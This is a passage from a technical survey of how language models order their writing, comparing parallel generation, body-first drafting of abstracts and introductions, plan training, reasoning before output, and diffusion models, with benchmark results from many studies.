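where a larger λ gives more weight to quality. The model then learned to prefer the best answer to the worst. By changing λ, the researchers produced a range of models, which they tested on 805 prompts against a version of Gemma trained to write in the normal order. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The most careful model won 52.3% of comparisons and was 1.21 times as fast. The fastest won 42.9% and was 1.93 times as fast.

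PASTA's figures are lower than Skeleton-of-Thought's 2.39 partly because they are geometric means. Most papers on parallel generation use the ordinary average, which would give 1.57 and 2.6 for the same results.

The researchers also tried Skeleton-of-Thought with Gemma. It did not speed up their own baseline model, and they attributed this to the model's limited ability to follow instructions. It made Google's official instruction-trained version 1.61 times as fast but lowered its win rate by 12 points. A PASTA model with almost the same speed-up, 1.62, had a 5-point drop in win rate. The comparison is rough because the two methods started from differently trained models, but it suggests that a model can learn better places to split an answer than a fixed list of points provides.

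### Filling in a plan by diffusion

*Planned Diffusion* (2025) keeps the short plan but changes how the model expands it. The model writes the plan from left to right, with a brief description of each passage. It then fills in all the passages together by diffusion. If c is the text so far, the probability of the plan z and the new text x is

p(z, x | c) = p_AR(z | c) · p_D(x | z, c)

with AR for the autoregressive step and D for diffusion. The model can repeat the two steps, so a later plan can take account of text that it has already filled in.

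*Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (Jin, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of PASTA's lead researchers, describes how a word in one passage can influence the next word in another when the model fills them in together. This matters for coherence. The passages provide little context at first because each starts as a row of blanks. In Skeleton-of-Thought and PASTA, the model writes each parallel passage without access to the others until they are finished. Even when the model fills in passages together, the plan fixes their number and lengths beforehand.

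On the benchmark used for PASTA, Jin found that Planned Diffusion offered a better trade-off between speed and quality than the other methods compared, and needed far fewer sequential steps than ordinary generation. Its win rate kept rising with further training, while the ordinary model's levelled off.

When a model writes many parts at once, it relies heavily on the plan to coordinate them. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) gave diffusion models written plans for the GSM8K school maths problems, then damaged the plans. Changing the numbers in a plan lowered accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, because the model worked out its own values, but substituting the wrong method lowered it by 16.3 points. On these problems, good plans helped diffusion models about twice as much as autoregressive ones, which can build a structure from the text they have already written. That advantage disappeared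 on two other sets of problems.

### An agent that stopped writing in parallel

All these tests used fairly short answers. The clearest account of expanding full reports in parallel comes from Lance Martin, an engineer at LangChain, a company that makes software for building applications on language models. In late 2024 he released a research agent that used one model call to divide the user's request into report sections (Martin, 2025). Separate workers then researched and wrote the sections in parallel, which made the agent fast.

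In an early version of the code, reproduced in DataHub's *Open Deep Research*, the agent first searched the web and planned the sections, and the user could approve the plan or ask for changes. Workers then wrote the researched sections in parallel. Each worker searched for sources, wrote 150 to 200 words and had a model grade the result, searching again if it failed. After all these sections were complete, the agent wrote the introduction and conclusion with the sections in its prompt. It also wrote these two in parallel, so it couldn't use either one when writing the other.

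The reports were sometimes disjointed. Martin then rebuilt the agent so that it could plan its research more freely, but each sub-agent still wrote its own section, and the problem remained. He finally moved all the writing to the end. In the version that LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025) describes, a supervisor divides the research among sub-agents, which work in parallel and send back cleaned-up findings with citations. The supervisor can assign more research if there are gaps. A single model call then writes the whole report from the findings.

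Writing the introduction last was not enough to make the report coherent. An introduction can describe the sections accurately, but it can't remove repetition or resolve contradictions between them. The prompt also limited the introduction to 50 to 100 words, focused on the report's motivation, which left little room for a summary.

LangChain's account describes a developer's experience, not an experiment. Martin reports that the final agent scored 43.5 on Deep Research Bench, which placed it in the top ten at the time, but he gives no scores for the earlier versions. He also changed how the agent did its research. In the more controlled test of RAPID, writing the sections in parallel harmed organisation only slightly.

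The LangChain case also doesn't show that one call is the best way to write a report. WebWeaver, which writes section by section, did worse when its writer had to read all the evidence at once. LangChain's sub-agents reduce that load by condensing their findings first. Its final call goes back to writing the introduction before the body, but it can draw on the research findings.

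## Writing the body first and the abstract or introduction last

A model that writes the introduction first has to predict the overall conclusion, even when its prompt contains all the research findings. Body-first generation avoids this because the model writes the introduction from a finished body that already contains the conclusion.

### The procedure

The method works with an ordinary model and has five steps:

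1. Collect the notes, data or results that the document will report.
2. Write the body from them, usually with an outline.
3. Put the finished body into the prompt for a new call.
4. Write the title, abstract or introduction.
5. Compare the opening with the body in both directions.

The model first draws the body b from p(b | r), where r is the notes, and then draws the front matter f from p(f | b). A developer could also include the notes in the second prompt, but the front matter may then contain facts that the body leaves out.

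The last step compares the opening with the body in both directions. The checker lists the opening's claims and looks for the passage in the body that supports each one, which catches contradictions and overclaiming. The checker also lists the body's main findings and looks for each of them in the opening, which catches omissions. If the body supports seven of the opening's eight claims, and the opening mentions three of the body's five main findings, the opening's support is 7/8 and its coverage is 3/5.

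The same comparison can catch loose references, such as a missing section mentioned in the introduction or an unexplained abbreviation in the body.

Software can do much of the work of checking numbers. Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues built such a check into data-to-paper, a platform that takes a dataset through statistical analysis to a complete paper, described in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024). The software labels every number in the material the model uses for the results section. The model has to attach the matching label to each number it writes, and the software sends the text back if a label is missing or wrong. When the model needs a number that the tables don't contain, such as a converted unit, it writes a formula and the software does the arithmetic. When it has no value, it must write "[unknown]", and the software abandons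 the run.

A developer could apply the same check to an abstract. It would catch a 4-point drop in blood pressure reported as 6 points, but it would miss a correct number attributed to the wrong group of patients.

### Leaving out, replacing or editing an early opening

In the simplest version of the method, the model writes the opening after the body is complete. Alternatively, it can write a provisional opening f₀, use it to guide the body, and then replace or edit it to produce the final opening f₁. In that case, the model draws the body from p(b | r, f₀). It then draws f₁ from p(f₁ | b) if it is replacing f₀, or from p(f₁ | b, f₀) if it is editing f₀.

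In both cases f₀ has already influenced the body, and replacing it afterwards doesn't undo that. The bakery's report can show how much this might matter. As before, the model's first guess is right 60% of the time, and a calculation that ignores the guess is right 95% of the time. Assume now that a model with an opening in its prompt bends the calculation to fit in a quarter of all reports. The body is then right in

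0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.8625

or about 86% of reports. Assume also that a newly written opening reports the body's answer correctly 98% of the time, and that a model editing an old opening misses one contradiction in five but makes no other mistakes.

| Method | Body right | Opening right | Opening contradicts body |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 86% | 60% | 31% |
| No opening until the end | 95% | 93% | 2% |
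| Provisional opening, replaced | 86% | 85% | 2% |
| Provisional opening, edited | 86% | 81% | 6% |

All these figures follow from invented assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured how often a provisional opening distorts a real report. But the row for the replaced opening illustrates a real danger, which is that comparing the opening with the body can miss errors they share. The two agree almost every time, even though 14% of the bodies contain the wrong answer.

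A provisional introduction is still useful because it usually defines the terms, scope and question for every section of the body. Without one, a report comparing leasing with buying may include insurance in "annual cost" in the leasing section but leave it out in the buying section. An introduction written last can define the term for the reader, but it can't correct the inconsistency between the finished sections.

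The easiest remedy is to write a provisional opening that gives the question, scope and definitions but not the answer, so that the model has no conclusion to fit the calculation to. Including a list of definitions in every prompt would also work, and the model could still write the whole opening at the end.

Editing a provisional abstract can also leave old claims in place. Suppose the abstract states that leasing saves money for most small businesses, but the body examines only one bakery. An editor who updates the amount saved may leave "most small businesses" unchanged because the phrase reads well. Keller's advice to completely rewrite an early abstract avoids this problem.

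### The writing order in two research systems

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that proposes machine learning ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. It finishes the experiments before it writes the paper. After each experiment the model takes notes in the style of a laboratory journal, and it later describes what each figure contains. It then writes the paper from these notes and the figures.

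The model then fills in a blank template in reading order: introduction, background, methods, experimental setup, results and conclusion. At each step it can read the sections it has written, and it is instructed to use only real results from the notes and figures. It adds the related work after a literature search. Finally, it revises the draft section by section to cut repetition and tighten the argument.

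The model therefore writes the introduction after it has the results but before it writes the results section. It doesn't have to invent numbers, but it does have to decide what they mean before writing them up. In the last pass, it can correct the introduction against a complete draft, so the introduction is a provisional opening that the model edits later. However, the stated aim of that pass is concision, so the model may overlook a claim in the introduction that is too strong but appears only once.

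Data-to-paper also completes its analysis before the writing starts, but its "Title & abstract" step comes before some of the other steps. Ifargan and colleagues stopped 50 runs at that point to save calls to the model, because they only wanted to check the analysis. The platform can use the title and abstract of the paper in progress to rank the articles its literature searches find, so the abstract serves partly as a plan. It can agree with the tables, but it can't reflect sections the model writes later unless the platform updates it.

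*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a successor to Lu's system that produced three papers for a peer-reviewed workshop. One scored above the average acceptance threshold for human papers. Reviewers judged each paper as a whole, so we can't tell from the scores whether the abstracts and introductions were accurate.

### What the final call reads

A model can write an abstract last and still base it on very little of the text. *AutoSurvey2* (Wu, Chia and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes literature surveys. It retrieves up to 1,500 papers on a topic, outlines eight sections, and searches again for the papers most relevant to each section. The model, GPT-4.1 in the tests, writes the main sections first and the abstract and conclusion last.

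For these last two parts, the software doesn't give the model the whole survey. It joins the section titles to the first 500 characters of each section. If sᵢ is a title and cᵢ the text of that section, the input is

s₁ + c₁[first 500] + … + s₈ + c₈[first 500]

That comes to about 4,000 characters, or some 600 words, however long the survey is. The model uses this text to write an abstract of 250 to 300 words and a conclusion of 400 to 500, which together will usually be longer than the text they summarise.

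The first 500 characters of a section often just introduce it. If the section on buying a van opened with "This section sets out the costs of ownership" and gave the total in its last paragraph, the abstract could mention that the report covers ownership costs but couldn't give the total. In a section of 6,000 characters, a finding that is equally likely to appear anywhere has about a one in twelve chance of falling within the first 500. This would be much less of a problem for sections that begin with their main result.

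The model also wrote those first 500 characters before the rest of the section. If it announced something at the start of a section and then left it out, an abstract assembled from these openings repeats the error. The students in Cheng's survey who wrote their abstracts from the introduction ran a similar risk.

Wu and colleagues made the cut to save tokens. Eight sections of 6,000 characters come to roughly 12,000 tokens, which current models can handle, and both STORM and ConvergeWriter write their openings from the full article. If length is a problem, the software could have the model summarize each section's findings in one sentence and use those summaries instead.

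An LLM judge gave AutoSurvey2's surveys an average of 4.76 out of 5 on ten topics. Wu and colleagues didn't score the abstracts separately or test abstracts written from the complete text, so the effect of writing them without it is unknown. Their software saves each section individually, so a user can regenerate one without repeating the whole process. The abstract will still summarise the old section, though, until the user runs the abstract step again.

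### Introductions written from an abstract

Systems for writing introductions differ in the input they use. In *Internalizing Academic Writing Workflows for Introduction Generation via Struct-Aware Policy Learning*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) use the paper's title, its abstract and extracted information about the experiments. Their method, StructPO, trains open models to write an outline and then the text for each of four parts: background, problem, method and contributions.

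An abstract is short and easy to read, and its author has already chosen the main points. But if the abstract overstates a result, the introduction will probably do the same. The experimental information gives the model some independent evidence, but much less than a full results section would.

The tests covered 1,176 papers from a 2025 conference on computational linguistics. An LLM judge rated the introductions for scientific and factual consistency, apparently out of 5. Five closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored at least 4.97, and the largest StructPO model scored 4.93. Strong models seem to have little trouble staying consistent with a short input. These scores don't measure whether the abstracts were accurate.

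The smallest StructPO model scored only 4.44 for consistency, yet it beat every closed model on the automated measures. Those measures score how closely an introduction resembles the original in meaning, length and structure, and a model can evidently learn to do well on them while getting more facts wrong.

### Introductions written from the results

In *LECTOR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to writing an introduction from an abstract, because real authors draw on the detailed parts of the paper. Their system first reads the methods, results and discussion and extracts a graph of statements, in which pairs of premises lead to conclusions by deduction, by generalising from cases or by inferring the best explanation. The graph ends in a single statement of the paper's central idea. The system then writes the introduction from the graph and the list of citations.

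The second step doesn't receive the paper itself, so a finding that is missing from the graph can't reach the introduction. AutoSurvey2's 500 characters have the same limitation, but AutoSurvey2 selects them by position, whereas LECTOR selects material for its role in the argument, wherever it appears.

Xiao and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 papers from *Nature Communications*. Eight experts then rated introductions to 20 other papers on a scale of 1 to 5, comparing LECTOR's with those by the same model before training, those by OpenAI's o3, and the published originals.

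| Aspect | LECTOR | o3 | Published original | Qwen3-4B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 4.05 | 4.00 | 3.74 | 2.51 |
| Writing quality | 3.91 | 4.12 | 3.54 | 2.51 |
| Use of citations | 2.99 | 3.51 | 3.21 | 2.06 |
| Completeness | 3.99 | 3.21 | 3.59 | 2.46 |
| Ranked first | 40.6% | 48.8% | 10.6% | 0% |

The experts rarely preferred the published introduction. LECTOR did best on completeness, the aspect closest to coverage, and its introductions often included specific results. One, for a paper on the electrical behaviour of a magnetic material, gave the formula the researchers had found and the range of values they had calculated. More detail also means more chances to make a mistake, and none of the four aspects directly measures whether the claims go further than the evidence.

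The graph may contribute little to accuracy. On a test set of 100 papers, a version that wrote the introduction without a graph scored 0.476 for consistency with the paper, compared with 0.486 for LECTOR. During training, "consistency" meant similarity to the published introduction, so a model could score lower for correcting an author's overstated claim.

*Towards AI-assisted Academic Writing* (Liebling, Kane and colleagues, 2025) describes a third system, which uses both the body and the abstract to write the introduction. A model compares each paragraph of the manuscript with the title and abstract of each cited work. A paragraph gets a vote each time its content is new compared with the cited work and also related to the manuscript's own abstract. The system summarises the paragraphs with enough votes, then writes the introduction from that summary and the older and newer literature.

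Liebling and colleagues tested this on 14 economics papers. They had a model extract 52 claims from the generated introductions and check them against the original introductions, which supported 47 of them, or about 90%. With so few claims, the true rate could plausibly be between 79% and 96%. The test counts a claim as wrong if it appears only in the body of the paper, and it ignores points that the new introductions left out.

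Their example of a poor result has the wrong emphasis. The original paper studied how the place where people live affects their income, using a volcanic eruption in Iceland that forced people to move. The generated introduction treated it as a paper about the long-term effects of natural disasters. The system's bias toward novelty may have caused this, since the eruption is what most distinguishes the paper from the works it cites. The model misjudged the paper's purpose despite having the body, whereas the paper's author would have known that purpose before starting to write.

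### How people and models revise abstracts

The experiments on editing are larger, though they measure style and approval more than accuracy. For *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) chose 45 computer science papers from 2024. GPT-4o extracted the passages needed for an abstract, the researchers checked them, and GPT-4o then used them to write the abstract.

In the experiment, 300 people with a background in computer science each edited three abstracts, with the extracted passages alongside. Three people gave malformed responses, so the analysis covers the other 297. Some participants received the published abstracts and others GPT-4o's, and half of each group knew which kind they had. Participants earned a bonus if reviewers accepted their work. The table shows the average number of single-character changes between the first and final versions, and the share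 of abstracts that at least two of three reviewers accepted.

| Starting abstract | Editor knew the source | Characters changed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Published | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

None of the differences in acceptance was statistically significant. With some editing, an abstract that GPT-4o wrote from selected passages did about as well with reviewers as the published one. This is encouraging for body-first generation, but the study defined acceptance in an unusual way. Reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one on a slider, where 50 meant the two were equally good. Only a score above 50 counted as acceptance, so an unedited published abstract should have scored 50 and not been accepted.

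The reviewers also didn't compare the abstracts with the papers, so if an editor had toned down an exaggerated claim in the published version, a reviewer could easily have mistaken the change for a loss.

Editors who didn't know the source changed about 65 fewer characters in GPT-4o's abstracts than in the published ones. They also found GPT-4o's abstracts more readable, and people edited more lightly when an abstract seemed readable. Anyone editing a provisional opening may therefore miss outdated claims, because a language model's first draft is fluent before it is accurate, and fluency appears to discourage close reading.

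Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analyzed the keystroke records of 869 of these editing sessions. They grouped the keystrokes into bursts and calculated how each burst changed the text on 25 measures of style. Before editing, GPT-4o's abstracts had clearer subjects and verbs and better-built sentences, while the published abstracts were more coherent from one sentence to the next. These differences remained after an average of 300 edits per session.

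Experienced editors also worked differently when they knew that a model had written the abstract. Among people with at least a master's degree, the share of restructuring fell by about 16 percentage points and the share of simple substitution rose by about 19. Substitution can correct a number or soften a verb, but it doesn't change which points the abstract includes, so an important finding missing from the first draft is likely to stay missing.

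Da Silva and colleagues gave the same abstracts to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to edit. When the prompt listed the style measures, the models raised the weaker half of the abstracts from an average percentile of 26.8 to 46.7. They made the stronger half slightly more concise but noticeably less coherent. Some of the improvement may be a drift towards a standard style, since replacing every abstract with an average one would also help the weak ones and harm the strong ones.

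The models also changed more than they were asked to. In 200 cases, the researchers asked them to improve only the piece of text that a person had edited, but the models often rewrote whole sentences. Even when the prompt specified a word or a phrase, they did this more often than people did. Someone who asks a model to correct one claim in an abstract therefore needs to recheck the whole abstract.

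### What the order secures

Writing the opening last mainly helps it agree with the body, because strong models seem to rarely contradict text they can read. Even so, the older models behind data-to-paper sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from a correct analysis. Ifargan and colleagues had the platform repeat a published study of newborns ten times. The study had found that a change in medical guidelines was associated with different treatment but not with different outcomes. All ten runs reproduced the analysis, and eight of the papers reported both findings correctly. The other two misinterpreted some results, and one of these errors affected the paper's overall conclusions.

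Writing the abstract last allows the model to include a result of "no difference", but such a result is still easy to leave out. Whether an abstract or introduction covers the body's main points depends on how much of the body the model reads in the final call and whether it picks the right points. AutoSurvey2 may not have the model read enough of the body, and in the introduction about the volcano, the model failed to pick the right points.

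Writing the body first gives least protection against claims that are too strong. Data-to-paper titled one of its papers "The Impact of Fruit and Vegetable Consumption on Diabetes Prevalence". The data came from a single-year health survey, which can show that people who eat more vegetables are less likely to have diabetes but not that vegetables are the reason. The paper's conclusion more carefully describes an inverse relationship. Another paper's title refers to the "impact" of diabetes on demographic factors, and its conclusion lists age and sex among the differences found, though diabetes can't change a person's age or sex.

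In the second paper, Ifargan and colleagues traced the main error to the step that set the research goal. The model had invented something at that step, and the paper's conclusions went beyond its analysis, which was correct. A false premise in a plan can therefore remain in the paper even when the results should have corrected it. Ifargan and colleagues found no major error in the fruit and vegetable paper. Every number in it could be right, and a check that compares only numbers would also accept its title.

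## Planning inside a single generation

A body-first system makes at least two calls to the model and needs software to put the opening above the body. Developers can get part of the benefit from a single generation by training the model on plans, so that it organises a document better from the start, or by letting it reason at length before the document begins. Models that don't have to write in reading order could also, in principle, settle the body before the abstract.

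### Training on plans recovered from finished articles

Writers rarely publish their outlines, so developers have few real plans to train a model on. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Planning into Single-Turn Long-Form Text Generation*, derived plans from finished articles, much as Fan and colleagues had done with stories. They had Google's Gemini Ultra read each article and write several candidate plans, made up of a summary, an outline and a list of key information.

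Software then multiplied each candidate's length score by its agreement score and picked the candidate with the highest result. The agreement score combines how well the article supports the plan with how well the plan covers the article, so it works in both directions, like the comparison between an opening and its body.

The researchers fine-tuned a second model, Gemini Pro, on a mixture of two tasks. It either wrote the article directly from the source material or wrote the plan and then the article in the same output. Each task had its own prompt, so a user could later ask for either. One set of training examples paired 33,497 academic papers with news reports about them, and the reports average about 700 tokens. The other set had 1,900 Wikipedia articles, for which the model received only the topic.

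The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words an article shares with the one a person wrote.

| Training and output | Science news | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 37.16 | 28.51 |
| Trained on articles only | 46.66 | 42.61 |
| Trained with plans, writes only the article | 48.63 | 45.65 |
| Trained with plans, writes the plan first | 49.39 | 47.07 |

Roughly 70% of the gain from plans remained when the model wrote an article without a visible plan. Human experts also preferred these articles to those from the model trained only on articles. Those without a visible plan won 3.6 comparisons for every loss on science news and 1.56 for every loss on Wikipedia, with 50 items in each set.

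This result depends on the training mixture. When Liang and colleagues trained the model only on plans followed by articles, with no examples of direct writing, it still did well at writing science news directly, scoring 48.94. On Wikipedia, its score fell to 35.49, well below that of the model trained without plans. A model may need some training on direct writing to write well without a plan.

Asking for a plan without such training can also lower a model's score. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a newer model, scored 43.93 on science news when it wrote the article directly and 40.62 when it planned first. After training with plans, the two scores were 46.32 and 46.53, so writing the plan made almost no difference.

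Liang and colleagues also report that a single call beat two separate calls on science news, scoring 49.39 against 46.76. But the model had not been trained to write an article from a plan in its prompt, as the second call requires, so the comparison is weak evidence about pipelines in general.

The order of the plan is also a problem, because the prompt asks for the summary first, then the outline, and the key information last. In training, the summary came from a finished article, but when the model writes something new, it has to summarise an article that doesn't exist yet. That may do little harm when the prompt includes an academic paper, but when it gives only a Wikipedia topic, the summary is a guess, and the key information and article follow from it. Reversing the order would be easy to try. ROUGE would be a poor measure of the result, because an article can share most of its words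 with the original and still get the main finding wrong.

### Reconstructing the thinking behind a text

A summary and an outline leave out the alternatives that a writer considered and rejected. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, tried to reconstruct this kind of thinking too. For a request x and a good text y, they searched for the thinking z that makes y least surprising to a language model:

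z* = arg min PPL(y | x, z)

PPL stands for perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10.

Nobody can try every possible z, so the search starts with one and improves it step by step. A model first writes a rough plan for the text. Then, with the finished text in its prompt, it proposes more detailed versions of one segment of the plan. The software tries each version in the plan and keeps whichever one, including the original, gives the lowest perplexity. This revision repeats until the perplexity is low enough or the search reaches its limit on rounds.

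A plan that contained the whole text would make the text very easy to predict, so the prompts forbid copying. The prompts also include instructions to use phrases such as "Wait, that's a bit...", which is why the reconstructed thinking contains hesitations. The result is a line of thought that could have led to the text, but there's no reason to believe that the author followed it.

The researchers produced 20,000 of these examples, mixed them with existing ones about mathematics, code and science, and fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion parameters. LLM judges scored its writing on three benchmarks. The last column shows the average score across WritingBench's six subject areas.

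| Training data | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, creative text | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.28 | 87.48 | 71.8 |
| First plans, without the search | 83.20 | 84.48 | 68.0 |
| Only the existing examples | 82.93 | 73.73 | 62.7 |

The bottom row is weak evidence for the value of the thinking, because that model's training data lacked both 20,000 good texts and the thinking behind them. A model trained on the same texts without the thinking would have been a better comparison. The middle row is more useful because only the quality of the thinking changes. On LongBench-Write, a test of very long output, the search accounts for nearly all of the gain.

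*Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) extends the idea to whole software repositories, reconstructing how each might have been made, including its design, the order of its files and the use of tools.

### Reasoning before the opening

Reasoning models work through the task in a long passage of text, usually hidden from the reader, before they start their reply, so the reply's opening is not the first thing they write.

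The largest reported effect on long writing comes from *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025). Its model learned by reinforcement rather than by imitating example texts like those from AgentWrite. The model wrote several versions of a text, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score combined length, format and a rating from a reward model trained on human preferences. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one that had to plan and reflect before writing and one that had to write immediately.

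At first the version that reasoned scored close to zero for writing quality, but it later overtook the other. On Arena-Write, a set of 100 writing requests made for the study, it reached an Elo rating of 1221 against 668. Under the usual Elo formula, the chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a rating, so a gap of 553 points implies that the reasoning version would win about 96% of direct comparisons.

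On WritingBench, however, the same two models scored 8.12 and 8.04 out of 10, which is hard to reconcile with the larger gap on Arena-Write. The benchmarks also give conflicting results for LongWriter-8B and Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 7.91 and 7.90 on WritingBench but have Arena-Write ratings of 457 and 911. One reason to be cautious about the larger gap is that Qwen2.5-72B was both the judge on Arena-Write and the starting point for the reward model. Training may have taught the reasoning version to write text that Qwen2.5-72B rates highly.

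Other tests suggest a moderate benefit:

- *ACE-RL* (2025) reports that reasoning raised the WritingBench score of Qwen-3-1.7B, a very small model, from 64.42 to 69.30 out of 100. After training for long-form writing, the scores were 76.94 without reasoning and 79.88 with it. Training helped more than reasoning did, and it left less for reasoning to add.
- *R2-Write* (2026) describes the gains on open-ended writing as modest and offers an explanation. In mathematics, models benefit from checking their work and abandoning bad ideas. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models in the study rarely did either when they reasoned about writing.
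- *UniCreative* (2026) found that compulsory planning hurt short texts. A small Qwen3 model that always planned scored 64.2%, and it reached 90.0% after training that let it skip the plan. The training may have improved its writing in other ways too.

These tests mostly reward fluent, well-organised prose. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model for LongWriter-Zero isn't designed to capture detailed factual accuracy. The result therefore can't show whether reasoning makes an opening more faithful to its body.

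*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) comes closer, because its tasks hold the model to a given set of claims. Turning reasoning on improved the results of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on nearly every task. The exception was XSum, a news summarisation task, where the effect was mixed. XSum is also the task most like writing an abstract from a finished body. The runs without reasoning also used strong repetition penalties, which could have made it harder to restate the claims accurately.

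### When reasoning is a plan and when it is a draft

How much the reasoning helps the opening depends on what the reasoning contains. If the model only lists headings and decides on a tone, it has written an outline. If it also works out the costs for the bakery's report, it has the answer but no draft of either section. The reasoning is a full draft only when the model writes out the sections themselves. The opening can then also reflect the body's emphasis, qualifications and the wording of its claims.

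Writing a full draft in the reasoning of a single generation wastes tokens. The opening must come before the body in the reply, so the model writes the body once in the reasoning and again in the reply. A 3,000-token body therefore takes about 6,000 tokens. In a body-first pipeline, the model writes the body once and reads it back to write the opening, which software then moves to the top.

Copying also introduces a risk. Suppose the draft b₀ gives the saving from leasing as £900, and the model writes an opening f from it. If the model then corrects the figure to £700 as it writes the final body b, the opening agrees with b₀ but contradicts b. This can't happen in a pipeline that writes the opening from the final text.

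Wu and colleagues suggest that drafting whole paragraphs in advance adds too little to justify the tokens it uses. Their models' reasoning grew longer during training and then levelled off, but they didn't compare a plan with a draft directly. Training also capped the output at 14,000 tokens, and if the reasoning counted towards that limit, a long draft would have left too little room for the text itself. For most reports, working out the main results first and leaving the prose for later seems a sensible compromise.

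### Infilling

In infilling, a model writes a missing passage using the text before and after it. For a missing abstract, nearly all of that text comes after. If the body says that a drug had no measurable effect in 35 children, the model can use that sentence when it writes the abstract.

An ordinary autoregressive model can learn to write a passage that fits the text after it if its developers rearrange some of the training texts. They cut out a passage, put the text that followed it first, add a marker, and place the passage at the end. The model still writes from left to right, but the later text is already in its context when it writes the passage.

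Other kinds of model don't need the rearrangement, and *A Survey on Parallel Text Generation* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) covers several. Masked models fill blanks using the text on either side. Edit-based models, such as the Insertion Transformer and the Levenshtein Transformer, start from a draft and improve it by adding words, and some can also delete or replace words. A model of this kind could write a body and then insert an opening above it.

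Infilling an opening draws it from p(f | b), the distribution of openings given the body. The final call of a body-first pipeline does the same, so infilling gives the model no extra information. Training a model to fill gaps might help it write an opening that leads smoothly into the first section, but a model that follows instructions can be told how long the abstract should be and what it must cover. No published test seems to compare infilled openings with those written by an ordinary second call.

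### Diffusion models and the order of writing

The chain rule works in any order. If σ lists the positions of a text in the order in which a model fills them, then

p(x) = ∏ₜ p(x_σ(t) | x_σ(1), …, x_σ(t−1))

An autoregressive model always generates tokens in the order σ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A masked diffusion model can choose σ as it generates. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and predicts the remaining blanks again with the kept tokens as context. In the usual setting a kept token never changes, so the model can still commit to a token too early.

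Yu and colleagues told LLaDA-8B to write the answer above the reasoning, and also recorded at which of the 256 steps it filled in the answer.

| Formula | Step, forced left to right | Step, most confident first |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| X + Y − Z | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 11.9 | 63.1 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 13.4 | 203.1 |

LLaDA produced harder answers later because its confidence in them was lower. The delay couldn't make up for a lack of ability, and LLaDA solved only one of the 109 problems with the last formula. On the second formula, it answered too early, almost at once, and its accuracy stayed at about 55%.

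Relying on a model's confidence is risky when generating a document, because the model may assign a high probability to a stock phrase such as "this report shows that leasing is cheaper" before it has compared any costs.

A model's ability to delay its answer also depends on its training. Dream-7B is a diffusion model adapted from an autoregressive one, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by about 46% when the answer had to come first. LLaDA's accuracy hardly changed, while that of the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B fell by 67%.

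If the only aim is a correct answer at the top of the page, it is easier to have a model reason first and then use software to move its answer to the top. On Yu's problems, Qwen did far better when it reasoned first than LLaDA did when it answered first.

*Answer First, Reason Later* used the ordinary layout, with reasoning above the answer, and found that letting the model choose the order in which it filled the blanks lowered accuracy. On 1,069 GSM8K questions, LLaDA-8B filled in the answer before most of the reasoning 15.9% of the time. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised this to 24.5%. When the model could fill only blanks within 16 positions of the leftmost one, accuracy with the step-by-step prompt rose from 74.3% to 83.2%.

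The two studies are consistent. Models do better when the reasoning comes before the answer, so freedom to write out of page order helps when the answer appears first on the page and hurts when the reasoning does. A report contains both layouts, because its abstract states conclusions before the evidence, while each section of the body normally presents the evidence first.

Results on length are harder to reconcile. Yu and colleagues found that LLaDA was worse at judging the order with 256 positions to fill than with 64. But *Answer First, Reason Later* reports that restricting the order helped less on harder maths problems when there was more space.

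| Positions available | Reasoning filled in after the answer (median) | Gain from restricting the order, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% | 9.3 |
| 512 | 77% | 8.1 |
| 768 | 46% | 1.2 |
| 1,024 | 2% | 0.4 |

When LLaDA-8B had few positions to fill, it fixed its answer early and used most of the remaining positions for reasoning that could no longer affect the answer. With 1,024 positions, it generated only 2% of its reasoning after fixing the answer in the median response, but at least 10% in about 43% of responses. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting what would happen in a 5,000-word report.

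Layout also affects how early a model fills in its answer. When the answer had a single reserved position, LLaDA-8B filled it after 2% of the steps, compared with 23% in free-form maths, though the tasks also differed. A report template with an empty line for "Recommendation" might likewise lead a model to fill in that line too early.

### Tests on whole documents

The work on recovered plans and on reasoning includes whole articles and stories, but the scores cover each text as a whole, so they don't isolate any improvement in the openings. There seems to be no test of diffusion models that compares the opening of a full document with its body.

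Part of the reason is model size. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) write in *Generative Frontiers* that researchers typically first try new diffusion methods on models with about 150 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. They also warn that a common measure, how predictable the output is to another model, can be uninformative by itself.

Some work has applied diffusion models to longer text. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) had them write 16 stories for each of 250 prompts and made the stories more varied without making them less coherent, according to GPT-4o. *SA-DiffuSeq* (2025) covers long documents, including scientific ones. Measures of variety and general coherence don't show whether an abstract matches the results below it.

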